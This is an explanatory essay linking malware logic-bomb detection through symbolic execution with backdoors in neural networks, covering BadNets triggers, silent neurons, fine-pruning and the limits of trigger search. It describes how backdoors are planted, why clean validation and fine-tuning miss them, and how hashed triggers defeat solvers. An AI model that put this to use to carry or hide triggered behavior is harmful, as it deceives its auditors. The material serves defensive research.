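# Rarely taken activation paths and hidden triggered behavior in neural networks

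## Logic bombs, backdoors and activation paths

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, a long list of numbers set by training on examples. A backdoor is a behavior that someone has planted in a trained network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature or condition the planter chose. On all other inputs the network behaves normally. A logic bomb, an older and similar problem in computer security, is harmful code in a program that runs only when a specific, usually rare, condition holds. Malware analysts have tools that steer a program down its rarely taken paths until the harmful code runs in a safe environment. A neural network has something like these paths, and the idea of searching them for backdoors relies on that similarity.

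### A date check in a worm

In *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues work through a small program in the style of MyDoom, a worm that attacked websites on set dates. The program reads the computer's clock and uses four nested tests to check whether the day is 9, the hour is 10, the month is 11 and the minute is 6. It floods a website with traffic only if all four tests succeed, so the attack can start only at 10:06 on 9 November. Brumley and colleagues call the four tests together the trigger condition, and the clock reading that satisfies them the trigger values.

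This worm's condition holds for one minute of the 525,600 in an ordinary year, so someone who runs the worm to find out what it does will almost certainly see nothing, even if they set the clock at random. Analysts usually run a suspicious program in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that logs the program's actions. Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues point out in *Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs* that such a run is short and can reveal only behavior whose code executes.

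Real logic bombs can be harder to detect than the textbook example. Security Affairs' *Nine NuGet packages disrupt DBs and industrial systems with time-delayed payloads* describes malicious add-ons for Microsoft's .NET software, some with trigger dates of August 8, 2027 and November 29, 2028. After the trigger date, the code has only a 20% chance of killing the running process, so a test with the clock set past that date may still miss it.

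Conditions other than a date can trigger a logic bomb. *TriggerZoo* (Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein, 2022) gives the example of an Android app that takes a photograph and sends it off only if the phone is on a Russian network and has at least two cameras. The camera check also screens out the emulated phones on which analysts tend to run apps. Reading the code may not reveal a logic bomb either, because it is often one plain "if" statement, and ordinary software contains many of those. The collection that Samhi and colleagues built for testing detectors therefore contains 166 apps whose triggered behavior is harmless, as well as 240 with logic bombs.

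### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put the same kind of hidden condition into image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They considered a customer who pays an outside party to train a network, checks its accuracy on images the trainer never had, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough.

Their first trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a picture of a handwritten digit. They had checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary picture, so none would set off the backdoor by accident. They tried all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another, such as reading a 1 with the bright pixel as a 5. Compared with a network trained without the backdoor, the error on clean data (pictures without the trigger) rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly.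 When the pixel was present, the networks gave the planted answer at least 99.91% of the time.

The customer's validation set, the held-out images used for checking, misses the backdoor because it contains only clean data. Adding a million more ordinary digits would not help, because their corners would also be dark and would not activate the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues backdoored a traffic-sign detector so that it classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. They tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note, and each caused the network to misclassify more than 90% of stop signs. Average accuracy on clean images ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it on it, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.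 *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) replicated a backdoor that makes a face-recognition network identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. That network classified 97.8% of clean faces correctly, and its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behavior occurs, was 100%.

An analyst who takes the worm apart may find the line that compares the clock with a constant, but a network has no such line. Gu and colleagues explain that an attacker would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to change the answer when the trigger appears. But the customer fixes the architecture in advance, so the trigger detector has to share weights with the rest of the network. Even so, some neurons in the traffic-sign networks responded only to the trigger, which is why the comparison with rarely run code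 is worth pursuing.

### Neurons as branches

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result *z* through an activation function. In many networks this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, *z*), which leaves a positive *z* unchanged and turns anything else into zero. The neuron is on if its output is above zero and off if it is zero.

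A ReLU neuron is already an "if" statement, since it returns its pre-activation *z* if *z* > 0 and returns 0 otherwise. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepCheck, a tool that rewrites a trained network as an ordinary program in which each neuron becomes a branch. Running an image through the network then amounts to following one path through the program.

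Program analysts describe a path by its path condition, the constraints an input must satisfy to follow it. Each test *c* along the path adds a constraint, which is *c* if the path takes the "then" branch and the negation of *c* if it takes the "else" branch. Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of values, collects these constraints, and solves them to find an input that follows the path.

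An activation pattern records the path an input takes through a ReLU network by listing which neurons are on and which are off. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) writes the pattern as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per neuron, and calls the set of inputs that share a pattern its activation region. Each region is a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape defined by finitely many linear inequalities. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) explains that when the states of all earlier neurons are fixed, the sum entering the next neuron is a linear function of the input, so that neuron's state adds one linear inequality. The region is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

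A tiny network from Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, shows the steps. It has two inputs and two layers of two neurons:

- *a* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *b* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *c* = ReLU(0.5*a* − 0.2*b*) and *d* = ReLU(−0.5*a* + 0.1*b*)

The score for class 1 is *c* − *d*, and the score for class 2 is *d* − *c*. On the input (1, −1), the neurons compute *a* = 2, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0, so the pattern is on, off, on, off, and class 1 wins by 1 to −1. This pattern gives a path condition. For *a* to be on, *x*₁ − *x*₂ must be positive, and for *b* to be off, *x*₁ + *x*₂ must be zero or less. The second layer adds no further conditions, because when *b* is zero, the sum entering *c* is 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is positive, and the sum entering *d* is its negative. These two inequalities therefore describe the whole region, and class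 1 wins everywhere in it, so one run on one input yields a proof about infinitely many inputs. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) turns this neuron-by-neuron analysis into formal rules for symbolic execution.

The correspondence, then, is this:

| In a program | In a ReLU network |
|---|---|
| A conditional branch | A ReLU neuron |
| The branch taken | The neuron's state, on or off |
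| An execution path | An activation pattern |
| The path condition | The linear inequalities that define the activation region |
| Trigger values | An input that contains the trigger |

The analogy is mathematically exact, but it is less reliable for judging what is suspicious. Almost every run of the worm takes one of a few paths, and the rare exception is the one that matters. Full activation patterns divide inputs much more finely. Gopinath and colleagues (2019) note that the region of inputs sharing a pattern may contain only one input and a few others very close to it. A harmless new photograph may well produce a pattern that no earlier photograph produced, so the rarity of a complete pattern is weak evidence of a backdoor.

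Two inputs with the same activation pattern can also get different labels, because the class scores still vary with the input when every neuron's state is fixed. DeepCheck exploits this. In one demonstration, it changed a single pixel in a picture of a 3 so that the network labeled it an 8, while every neuron stayed in the same state.

Researchers therefore mostly work with patterns coarser than the full one. In the broad sense, an activation path consists of the active or most influential neurons in each layer through which an input determines the output. Each method has its own rule for choosing these neurons. Partial patterns can be quite informative. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) extract rules that fix the on/off states of some neurons in one layer and leave the rest free. One such rule, learned from a 32-neuron layer of a digit classifier, covered 917 training images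 of the digit 2. Of the test images that satisfied it, 94.66% were 2s that the network classified correctly.

### Ten pixels and one neuron

A made-up case small enough to check by hand will be useful throughout. Take ten pixels of an image, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. On clean data their sum never exceeds 8. One ReLU neuron computes

*s* = ReLU(*x*₁ + … + *x*₁₀ − 9.8)

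and the target class, the one the attacker wants, leads the correct class by

*m* = −3 + 50*s*.

When *m* is negative the correct class wins, and when *m* is positive the target class wins. (In a real network the lead would vary from image to image even on clean data. The constant −3 just keeps the arithmetic short.)

| Input | Sum of pixels | *s* | Activation pattern | *m* | Winning class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
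| All ten pixels at 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 (off) | −3 | Correct |
| Brightest clean image | 8 | 0 | 0 (off) | −3 | Correct |
| All ten pixels at 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 (on) | 7 | Target |

With a single neuron, the activation pattern is a single digit. The path condition for 0 is that the pixels sum to at most 9.8, and for 1 that they sum to more. This works like the worm's date check, except that it tests total brightness instead of the date.

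Measuring accuracy on clean data can't detect the backdoor, because *s* is zero on all of it. Random images would almost never activate the neuron either. If each pixel is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that the sum exceeds 9.8 is 0.2¹⁰/10!, or about three in a hundred trillion. Monitoring the neuron helps a little, because an auditor would notice that it never turns on, but a useless neuron left over from training could look the same. Even turning the neuron on doesn't always flip the answer, because *m* becomes positive only once *s* exceeds 0.06.

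### Three meanings of "dormant"

Papers on backdoors often call such a neuron dormant, and the word needs watching, because it has three uses.

Liu and colleagues define a dormant neuron as one whose output equals zero. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a study of language models, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) use the term for a neuron whose removal barely changes the model's predictions on normal inputs. A neuron that always outputs zero on clean data also meets the second definition on that data, because setting its output to zero changes nothing. But a neuron can be active on every input and still barely affect predictions, because its outgoing weights are tiny or because other neurons do the same job. Auditors who select neurons by output may therefore flag different ones than auditors who select them by influence.

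*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) applies the word to a whole backdoor that a defense has disabled but not removed. The original trigger no longer works, but a modified one may. A backdoor can fit this description whether or not any neuron's output is zero.

"Silent" is the safer word for the first sense, stretched slightly to describe a neuron whose output is zero or near zero on clean data. A backdoor neuron responds to the trigger and helps cause the hidden behavior. The neuron in the ten-pixel example is both silent and a backdoor neuron, but whether the two properties usually occur together has to be tested by experiment.

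### Two questions for an auditor

In the ten-pixel example, the hidden behavior is on a rarely taken path by construction. In a real network, whether it is on such a path depends on how the backdoor was introduced, and an attacker who expects the auditor to look for silent neurons has good reason to avoid them.

If the behavior sits on such a path, a solver would find a triggering input at once in the ten-pixel example, but searching a real network is much harder. The digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked is small, yet one of its layers has 512 ReLU neurons, which allows 2⁵¹² on/off combinations, a number with 155 digits. Many of those combinations are impossible because no input produces them, but the rest are still too many to list. Even a single path can be hard to analyze. Gopinath and colleagues (2018) found that building the path condition for one image could take considerable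 time, and that solving it with just one pixel left unknown could be difficult for the solvers of the day.

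## How malware analysts find triggers on rare program paths

An analyst who suspects a logic bomb can run the program, see no malicious behavior, read some of the machine code, guess which input to change, and run it again. Brumley and colleagues say the analyst repeats this cycle until they run out of time or patience, or get lucky. Their tool, MineSweeper, replaces this guesswork with symbolic execution. It works on the compiled program because malware rarely comes with its source code.

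### Solving the worm's date check

The analyst first chooses the trigger types, meaning the kinds of input that might set off hidden behavior, such as the clock, the keyboard or network messages. For the worm, the trigger type is the Windows function that returns the date and time. The analyst also specifies where in memory the function stores its result. If the analyst doesn't know which trigger types to choose, MineSweeper can record which inputs the program reads and list them as candidates.

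MineSweeper then runs the program inside an emulator, a simulated computer, and replaces each byte of the chosen input with an unknown. When an instruction uses an unknown, the tool builds a formula instead of computing a number. All other instructions run on ordinary values. This mixture is concolic execution, which Brumley and colleagues call mixed execution.

When a branch's test involves an unknown, the path splits in two. One path adds the test to its path condition, and the other adds the test's negation. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula, then checks each condition. If it finds values, the path is feasible and the values are an example input that follows it. If it proves that none exist, MineSweeper drops the path. MineSweeper also stops exploring a path if the solver runs out of time or memory, even though some input might follow it.

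The worm's four nested tests produce five paths:

| Path condition | What the worm does |
|---|---|
| day ≠ 9 | Nothing |
| day = 9, hour ≠ 10 | Nothing |
| day = 9, hour = 10, month ≠ 11 | Nothing |
| day = 9, hour = 10, month = 11, minute ≠ 6 | Nothing |
| day = 9, hour = 10, month = 11, minute = 6 | Floods the website |

These five paths cover every minute of the year. Each extra test in this worm adds one path for MineSweeper to explore, but multiplies the number of clock settings that someone guessing would have to try.

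The solver returns 10:06 on 9 November for the last path. MineSweeper then runs the worm normally in a controlled environment, intercepts its request for the time and supplies the solver's value, so the analyst can watch the attack.

### Four real programs

Brumley and colleagues tried MineSweeper on two email worms, a commercial keylogger (a program that records keystrokes), and TFN, a tool for flooding websites on command.

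| Program | Trigger input | Total time | Branches that depended on it | Instructions run symbolically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom | Clock | 28 minutes | 11 | 0.00136% |
| NetSky | Clock | 9 minutes | 6 | 0.00040% |
| Perfect Keylogger | Window title | 2 minutes | 2 | 0.00508% |
| TFN | Network messages | 21 minutes | 14 | 0.00052% |

Even in the keylogger, only about one instruction in 20,000 needed symbolic treatment. The reason is that a value becomes symbolic only if the program computes it from the chosen input. A worm reads the clock, compares the result with a few constants, and spends nearly all its remaining instructions on work that has nothing to do with the date, such as unpacking its own code or sending email. That work contains plenty of branches, but they go the same way whatever the date is, so there is nothing to fork. (In an image classifier, by contrast, nearly every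 neuron depends on the pixels.)

NetSky's six branches compare the day with 26, the month with 2, the year with 2004, and the hour with 6, 7 and 8. The worm therefore attacks between 6 and 9 in the morning on 26 February 2004. At any other time, it loops back and checks again. In MyDoom, the tool found two attack dates, 1 and 3 February 2004, and the date the worm stops spreading, 12 February. The dates for both worms match those the antivirus company Symantec had published.

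Analyzing the keylogger required some manual work. It records keystrokes only when the current window's title contains a chosen keyword, which it checks for with a standard text-search function that compares one character at a time. MineSweeper forked at each comparison and made very slow progress. Brumley and colleagues then replaced the function with a short hand-written summary of its effect, and the analysis finished in two minutes.

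Brumley and colleagues tested only four programs, and they could check their answers because the worms' triggers were already public. The results are good evidence that the method handles ordinary date and keyword checks, but they don't show how often it would miss a trigger. In a later survey, *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, Bailey and Nicholas (2025) report that BINSEC/SE, a tool from 2016, discovered 43 new behaviors in 11 malware samples by recording a first run of each and then systematically reversing its branches.

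### Recognizing code that did not run

Exploring paths takes minutes per program, which is slow when tens of thousands of new samples arrive each day. Milani Comparetti and colleagues therefore built Reanimator, a tool that looks for reused code instead of exploring paths. Malware writers copy code from one another, so once one sample has sent spam in a sandbox, Reanimator can use the code that sent it as a template for finding similar code in other samples, whether or not that code runs.

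They began by writing rules for nine behaviors as they look from outside. Sending spam, for example, means producing email traffic on network port 25. When a sample's behavior matches a rule, Reanimator traces it back to the responsible code in three passes:

1. It collects the instructions that prepared the relevant requests to the operating system or processed the replies.
2. It removes general-purpose routines, such as text search, that many harmless programs also contain.
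3. It adds any instruction that can't execute unless at least one of the collected instructions executes too.

The tool stores the branching structure of the resulting code as a set of fingerprints and searches other programs for them, taking about a quarter of a second per program.

Milani Comparetti and colleagues extracted six such models from a single bot, a program that takes orders from a remote operator, and searched 14,761 likely bots for matches. In earlier sandbox runs, 163 of these had spied on network traffic, while the models matched 474 for that behavior. Four had shut down other programs in the sandbox, while the models matched 462. None of their models matched any of 1,949 ordinary Windows system files.

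The comparison slightly overstates Reanimator's advantage, because none of the 163 bots caught spying in the sandbox was among the 474 it identified. Each model captures one way of coding a behavior, and the 163 had evidently used others. Changing the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, can also prevent a match. After the researchers rebuilt ten bots with Intel's compiler, five of the six models matched none of them. Fingerprints are therefore useful alongside running the samples but can't replace it.

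They are also little help with a new logic bomb. Milani Comparetti and colleagues point out that Reanimator can't detect one until at least one sample has set it off. A match shows only that the code is present, so the analyst still has to find out what triggers it.

### Judging the check instead of the action

Someone still has to decide whether the behavior MineSweeper uncovers is harmful. That is easy when a worm floods a website. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues) gives a harder example, a navigation app for soldiers that requests long routes instead of the shortest ones after a set date. The app is supposed to request routes, so an analyst could force it past the date check, watch it run and see nothing wrong.

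Their tool, also named TriggerScope, therefore concentrates on the check. It flags an Android app if a suspiciously narrow check guards a sensitive operation. Narrow checks include comparing the current time with a fixed date, the phone's position with fixed coordinates, or a text message with a fixed pattern. The list of sensitive operations is deliberately broad, covering file access and everything that requires an Android permission, because Fratantonio and colleagues expected to filter mainly by how narrow the check was.

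TriggerScope executes an app's compiled code symbolically, without running the app, and records how the code computes each value. It needs these records because compilation hides the meaning of a check. In the navigation app, the date comparison becomes a test of whether a number is zero. From its records, TriggerScope can recover that the number came from checking whether today is after 22 December 2016.

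The tool then works out the path condition for each block of code and simplifies it. Suppose the program enters a function only if *q* holds, and inside it a date check *p* chooses between two routes that later rejoin. The code after the join has the condition (*q* and *p*) or (*q* and not *p*). This simplifies to *q*, so the code doesn't depend on the date. Without the simplification, the tool would treat everything after a date check as date-triggered.

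Fratantonio and colleagues collected 9,582 presumably benign apps from the Google Play store, and the analysis finished within an hour for 9,327 of them. The successive steps narrowed these down as follows:

| Condition | Apps remaining |
|---|---|
| Contains a check on time, location or text messages | 1,386 |
| The check is narrow | 462 |
| It guards a sensitive operation | 117 |
| It isn't a known harmless pattern, such as comparing a date with zero | 35 |

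The tool's false-positive rate was 0.38%. It also flagged all 14 malicious apps in a separate set. A team had written eleven of these for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to resemble state-sponsored malware.

In most of the 35 apps, the checks had an innocent purpose. One app displays "Welcome to Yamagata Station!" when the user is near that station in Japan. But two had backdoors that nobody had reported. RemoteLock, an app for locking a phone remotely, unlocked the phone for anyone who texted it a particular long string. MyRemotePhone replied with the phone's location to any text that contained two keywords.

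### A false-positive rate that did not replicate

With so few false alarms, an app store could screen every app it receives. Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, tested whether the result would hold. They couldn't obtain TriggerScope, so they rebuilt it from the published description and named their version TSOpen.

Samhi and Bartel assembled 11,338 benign apps with the same properties as the original set. TSOpen finished analyzing 7,297 of them and flagged 3,099, where TriggerScope had flagged 35. They report a false-positive rate of 27.3%, which is a share of all the apps they collected. As a share of the apps TSOpen finished analyzing, the rate is 42.5%. In a larger run on 508,122 benign and malicious apps, the rate was at least 17%, even when they counted an alarm as correct whenever at least one antivirus engine also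 flagged the app.

Many of these alarms arose because the list of sensitive operations was broad. The operation that appeared most often behind a flagged check just displays text on the screen. In another case, a library for scanning bank cards keeps trying to open the camera until a time limit passes, which the tool classifies as a time-triggered use of the camera.

Samhi and Bartel then tried to bring the rate back down. When they deleted entries from the list at random, they had to remove more than 90% of them to reach 0.38%. The tool then missed between 70% and 95% of a set of malicious apps, compared with 45.7% with the full list. They also brought the rate to 0.3% by ignoring all code outside the app's own package, the part that carries the app's name, but in some apps this meant ignoring over 93% of the code.

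It isn't clear why the two tools differ so much. The list of benign apps from the first study no longer exists, and Fratantonio and colleagues couldn't run their tool on the new apps. Samhi and Bartel suspect that TriggerScope had an unreported filter for common code libraries, but this can't be the whole explanation, because such a filter reduced their own count only from 3,099 to 1,701. TSOpen found the same triggers on the three malicious apps that Fratantonio and colleagues shared. Samhi and Bartel therefore reproduced the detection of known logic bombs in the little testing that was possible, but not the low false-positive rate.

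Samhi and Bartel still found the approach useful for a person investigating one app at a time. They inspected 200 apps by hand, starting from the checks that TSOpen had flagged, and could locate malicious code in under two minutes on average.

Samhi and Bartel also found apps that no rule about checks could classify as malicious or harmless. Exam Tool, for example, helps students cheat by turning text messages into vibration patterns, and a particular hard-coded word sets off a particular pattern. It has the form of a logic bomb, but they judged it not to be malicious. They concluded that harmful and harmless apps can use the same triggering code, so the analyst still has to judge what the code does.

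### Where the search breaks down

No tool can find every trigger in every program. If someone adds a harmful action to the end of a program, the action happens only if everything before it finishes. A tool that could always determine whether the action can happen could also determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Brumley and colleagues acknowledge the limit but point out that a tool can still work on the triggers that real malware contains.

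Path explosion causes more trouble in practice. The worm's four tests gave only five paths because a failed test ended the run. If a program continues to the next test whether or not the last one passed, *n* tests can give up to 2*ⁿ* paths, and thirty tests can give more than a billion. A loop that repeats an unknown number of times can produce an unlimited number of paths. Bailey and Nicholas explain that tools handle this by merging similar paths, limiting how often a loop repeats, or following the most promising paths first. Limiting repetitions can cause a tool to miss behavior that appears only after many of them.

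Sometimes the analysis can't reach a path because the solver can't solve its condition. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-1 turns an input into a short string of fixed length and is designed so that nobody can efficiently recover the input from the string. A program can store only the hash *y* of its trigger value and act when an input *x* has the same hash. The path condition, SHA1(*x*) = *y*, is easy to write down, but the solver would have to undo 80 rounds of scrambling to solve it.

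In *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) measured how much such obstacles matter. They wrote 62 tiny programs, each with a harmless "bomb" behind one kind of difficulty, and ran three popular tools on them. Angr set off 21 of the bombs, KLEE nine and Triton three. Raising the time limit from five minutes to thirty made no difference. None solved either of the two cryptographic programs or any of the five built around loops. The tools have changed since, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but better engineering is unlikely to make hashes easy to invert.

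A condition that a solver can't solve may still be easy to guess. In Xu and colleagues' hash example, the trigger is a single character, so an analyst could find it immediately by trying every character. If the worm stored a hash of its attack time, a solver couldn't recover the time, but an analyst could hash all 525,600 minutes of the year in about a second and look for the match. Hashing protects a trigger only if the trigger has too many possible values to try, as a long random password does.

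Brumley and colleagues also suggest skipping the condition and running the guarded code anyway. The analyst then sees what the program would do, but doesn't learn what triggers it or whether anything can. This fails if the guarded code is encrypted and can't be decrypted without the trigger. Samhi and Bartel describe a legitimate use of such encryption, by developers protecting the code that checks whether someone has tampered with their app.

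According to Bailey and Nicholas, constraint solving is still the main bottleneck, and exploring a program without guidance is often infeasible unless the program is trivial. They describe a test on 126 programs in which angr alone found crashes in 16. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs, found crashes in 68. Driller, which fuzzes until it gets stuck and only then uses angr, found them in 77. The test involved software bugs rather than malware, but recent malware tools also narrow the search. Malverse, for example, uses a statistical model to steer symbolic execution toward paths that are likely to be malicious. It then alters the sample so that the conditions on those paths hold and the hidden behavior runs.

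### What the search relies on

Path-directed search depends on explicit branches. MineSweeper forks only where the program tests a value, so it couldn't handle a program that used the date to calculate which instruction to run next. Brumley and colleagues thought they could add support for such programs by having the solver list the possible destinations, but someone would still have to know that the calculation chose between paths.

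The conditions on those branches also have to be solvable, or have few enough possible solutions to guess. When the hidden code runs, someone has to recognize the action as harmful. This is easy for port 25 traffic from a program that has no reason to send email, but a soldier's detour looks like any other route. A ReLU network has explicit branches, but whether it meets the other two requirements depends on its size and on what the backdoor makes it do.

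## Finding silent neurons and testing what they do

An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually has the trained network and some clean data, but not the trigger. A natural first step is to run the clean data through the network, record each neuron's outputs, and sort the neurons by their average output. Neurons that are silent on clean data rank last. In the ten-pixel example, the backdoor neuron's average is exactly zero, the lowest possible value.

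Many layers of an image classifier are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces an output at every position, and Liu and colleagues treat the whole filter as one neuron.

### Rare patterns and rare neurons

The auditor ranks single neurons rather than complete activation patterns because a complete pattern not seen before is only weak evidence of a backdoor. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) measured how often images share a pattern. If *n* images produce *m* different patterns, the redundancy ratio is (*n* − *m*)/*n*. It is zero when every image has its own pattern and close to one when nearly all images share a few. The ratio was almost zero for a range of standard classifiers of handwritten digits and small color photographs, so another ordinary image would probably have a new pattern too.

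The result doesn't hold for every network or every input. The ratio was close to one in the narrowest digit classifiers that He and colleagues trained, and above 0.8 when they fed random noise to a network trained on digits. Their explanation is that training divides the input space finely around real data and leaves it coarse elsewhere. A strange input may therefore have a more common pattern than a normal photograph.

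Measuring how rarely a single neuron turns on is much easier than measuring how rarely a complete activation pattern occurs. If a neuron stays off for 1,724 randomly chosen clean images, the size of the test set for one of the traffic-sign networks, the auditor can be 95% confident that it turns on for less than about 0.17% of such images. This bound comes from a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of images. The same method works for small groups of neurons, but not for complete patterns, because almost all possible patterns would be missing from any sample.

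Silent neurons are common in healthy networks, though. He and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kumar and others, which found that a large proportion of ReLU neurons in a trained network are either always on or always off across the whole training set. The ranking therefore produces a long list of suspect neurons, most of them probably harmless.

### Neurons that fire for a sticker

The first evidence that backdoor neurons might be on this list came from the stop-sign experiment. In 2017, Gu and colleagues compared the average outputs of the last convolutional layer on clean images and on images with the sticker. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the other neurons' outputs did not change.

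Where such neurons appear depends on the network. The backdoored digit classifiers had filters dedicated to the trigger in their first layer, but the traffic-sign networks had none there. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its sticker detector over several layers.

The three groups of neurons also kept firing for the sticker after Gu and colleagues retrained the network's final layers on clean images of Swedish traffic signs, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. The sticker lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. In a comparison network with no backdoor, it lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

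Making the three groups respond more strongly lowered accuracy with the sticker further, to 45.1% at one setting. This is evidence that the neurons help cause the misbehavior, though accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

Gu and colleagues suggested that auditors might identify the parts of a network that never activate during validation and inspect what they do, but they didn't try this. They had found the three groups of neurons by comparing clean images with triggered ones, which an auditor can't do without the trigger.

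### Pruning the quietest neurons first

A year later, Liu and colleagues tested the suggestion. They first confirmed that the face-recognition network with the sunglasses trigger had backdoor neurons that were silent on clean data. They found the same in a network that recognizes spoken digits, where a particular background noise made it report the next digit up.

They then pruned neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with those that had the lowest average output on clean data. They measured accuracy on clean data after each removal and stopped once it had fallen too far. In the ten-pixel example, pruning the only neuron fixes *s* at zero. The target class then trails by 3 on every input, so the backdoor is gone and no clean prediction has changed.

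Pruning tests causation in a way that watching activations can't. A neuron might respond to the trigger without influencing the answer, but if removing it stops the hidden behavior, the behavior depended on it. Liu and colleagues observed roughly three phases as they pruned:

1. The quietest neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and removing them changes nothing.
2. Next come neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs. Removing them lowers the attack success rate while clean accuracy holds steady.
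3. Finally, pruning reaches neurons that clean inputs use. Clean accuracy falls and the auditor stops.

Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs, while lowering clean accuracy by about 4%. The traffic-sign rate is harder to reduce because that backdoor did not target a particular label, so any wrong label counted as a success.

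The attack success rate began to drop sharply only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. In a layer of 256 filters, the size of the one they pruned in the speech network, that would be 174 to 210. Most of the silent neurons were therefore spare capacity rather than part of the backdoor. Earlier researchers had found the same spare capacity in ordinary networks when they pruned them to save computing power. A silent neuron isn't proof of tampering, because nearly every network probably has some.

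Someone without the trigger also can't see when the backdoor disappears, because clean accuracy stays flat while pruning removes unused neurons and backdoor neurons alike. The auditor can only keep pruning until clean accuracy falls, and a network with no backdoor would probably produce much the same curve. Pruning may therefore repair a network without revealing whether it had a backdoor. Liu and colleagues could use pruning as a causal test because they had planted the backdoors and could measure the attack success rate at each step.

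### Why retraining leaves silent neurons alone

An auditor might instead fine-tune the network, which means training it a little more on clean data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments this took minutes, while training a large image network from scratch could take days.

The trouble is that training adjusts a weight only if the weight affects the error on the training examples. In the ten-pixel example, write *v* for the factor of 50 that multiplies *s*, and *L* for the error, which depends on the target class's lead *m*. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the corresponding derivative:

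- For *v*, the derivative is *L*′(*m*) · *s*.
- For the weight on pixel *xᵢ*, it is *L*′(*m*) · *v* · *xᵢ* if the neuron is on, and zero if the neuron is off.

On clean data the neuron is off and *s* is zero, so both derivatives are zero. Fine-tuning on this data, for any length of time, leaves the neuron's weights unchanged, and the same ten bright pixels still activate it.

Pruning first removes many of the neurons that fine-tuning can't reach, and fine-tuning then recovers some of the accuracy that pruning lost. Liu and colleagues named the combination fine-pruning. The attack success rates that remained were:

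| Network | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The combination cost at most 0.2 percentage points of clean accuracy, and the traffic-sign network even improved, from 84.9% to 87.3%.

The speech and traffic-sign results fit the explanation well, but the face result doesn't. If the face network's backdoor neurons had been completely silent on clean data, fine-tuning alone should have left them in place, yet it removed the backdoor entirely. They may have had a small output on clean data, which would be enough for fine-tuning to change them.

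Some backdoors use the same neurons as ordinary behavior, so pruning silent neurons fails to remove them. Liu and colleagues built backdoors of this kind, and *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports another in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses.

### Better ways to pick out backdoor neurons

Researchers who have the trigger can identify backdoor neurons directly. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor neuron as one that, when pruned by itself, lowers the network's error on triggered inputs by more than a chosen threshold. Another measure, the trigger-activated change, takes less computation. It is a neuron's average output with the trigger minus its average output without it.

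*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) applies a similar comparison to whole paths in a network that detects computer intrusions. After identifying the trigger, the method compares the paths of triggered and clean data and cuts the connections that the backdoor uses. This can also remove some that clean data uses.

An auditor without the trigger needs a substitute for these measurements, such as low output on clean data. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) proposed another substitute, how easily a small change to the network's weights sets off the hidden behavior.

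They let each neuron's weights **w** and bias *b* vary by up to a fraction ε, so that it computes

ReLU((1 + δ) **w**·**x** + (1 + ξ) *b*), with δ and ξ between −ε and ε.

They then search for the changes to all neurons at once that cause the most errors on clean data. In the ten-pixel example, the weights are 1 and the bias is −9.8. For a clean image whose pixels sum to 5, with ε = 0.4, raising the weights to 1.4 and shrinking the bias to −5.88 gives *s* = 7 − 5.88 = 1.12, and the target class wins by 53 without any trigger. With ε = 0.1, even the brightest clean image leaves the neuron off, because 8.8 − 8.82 is negative.

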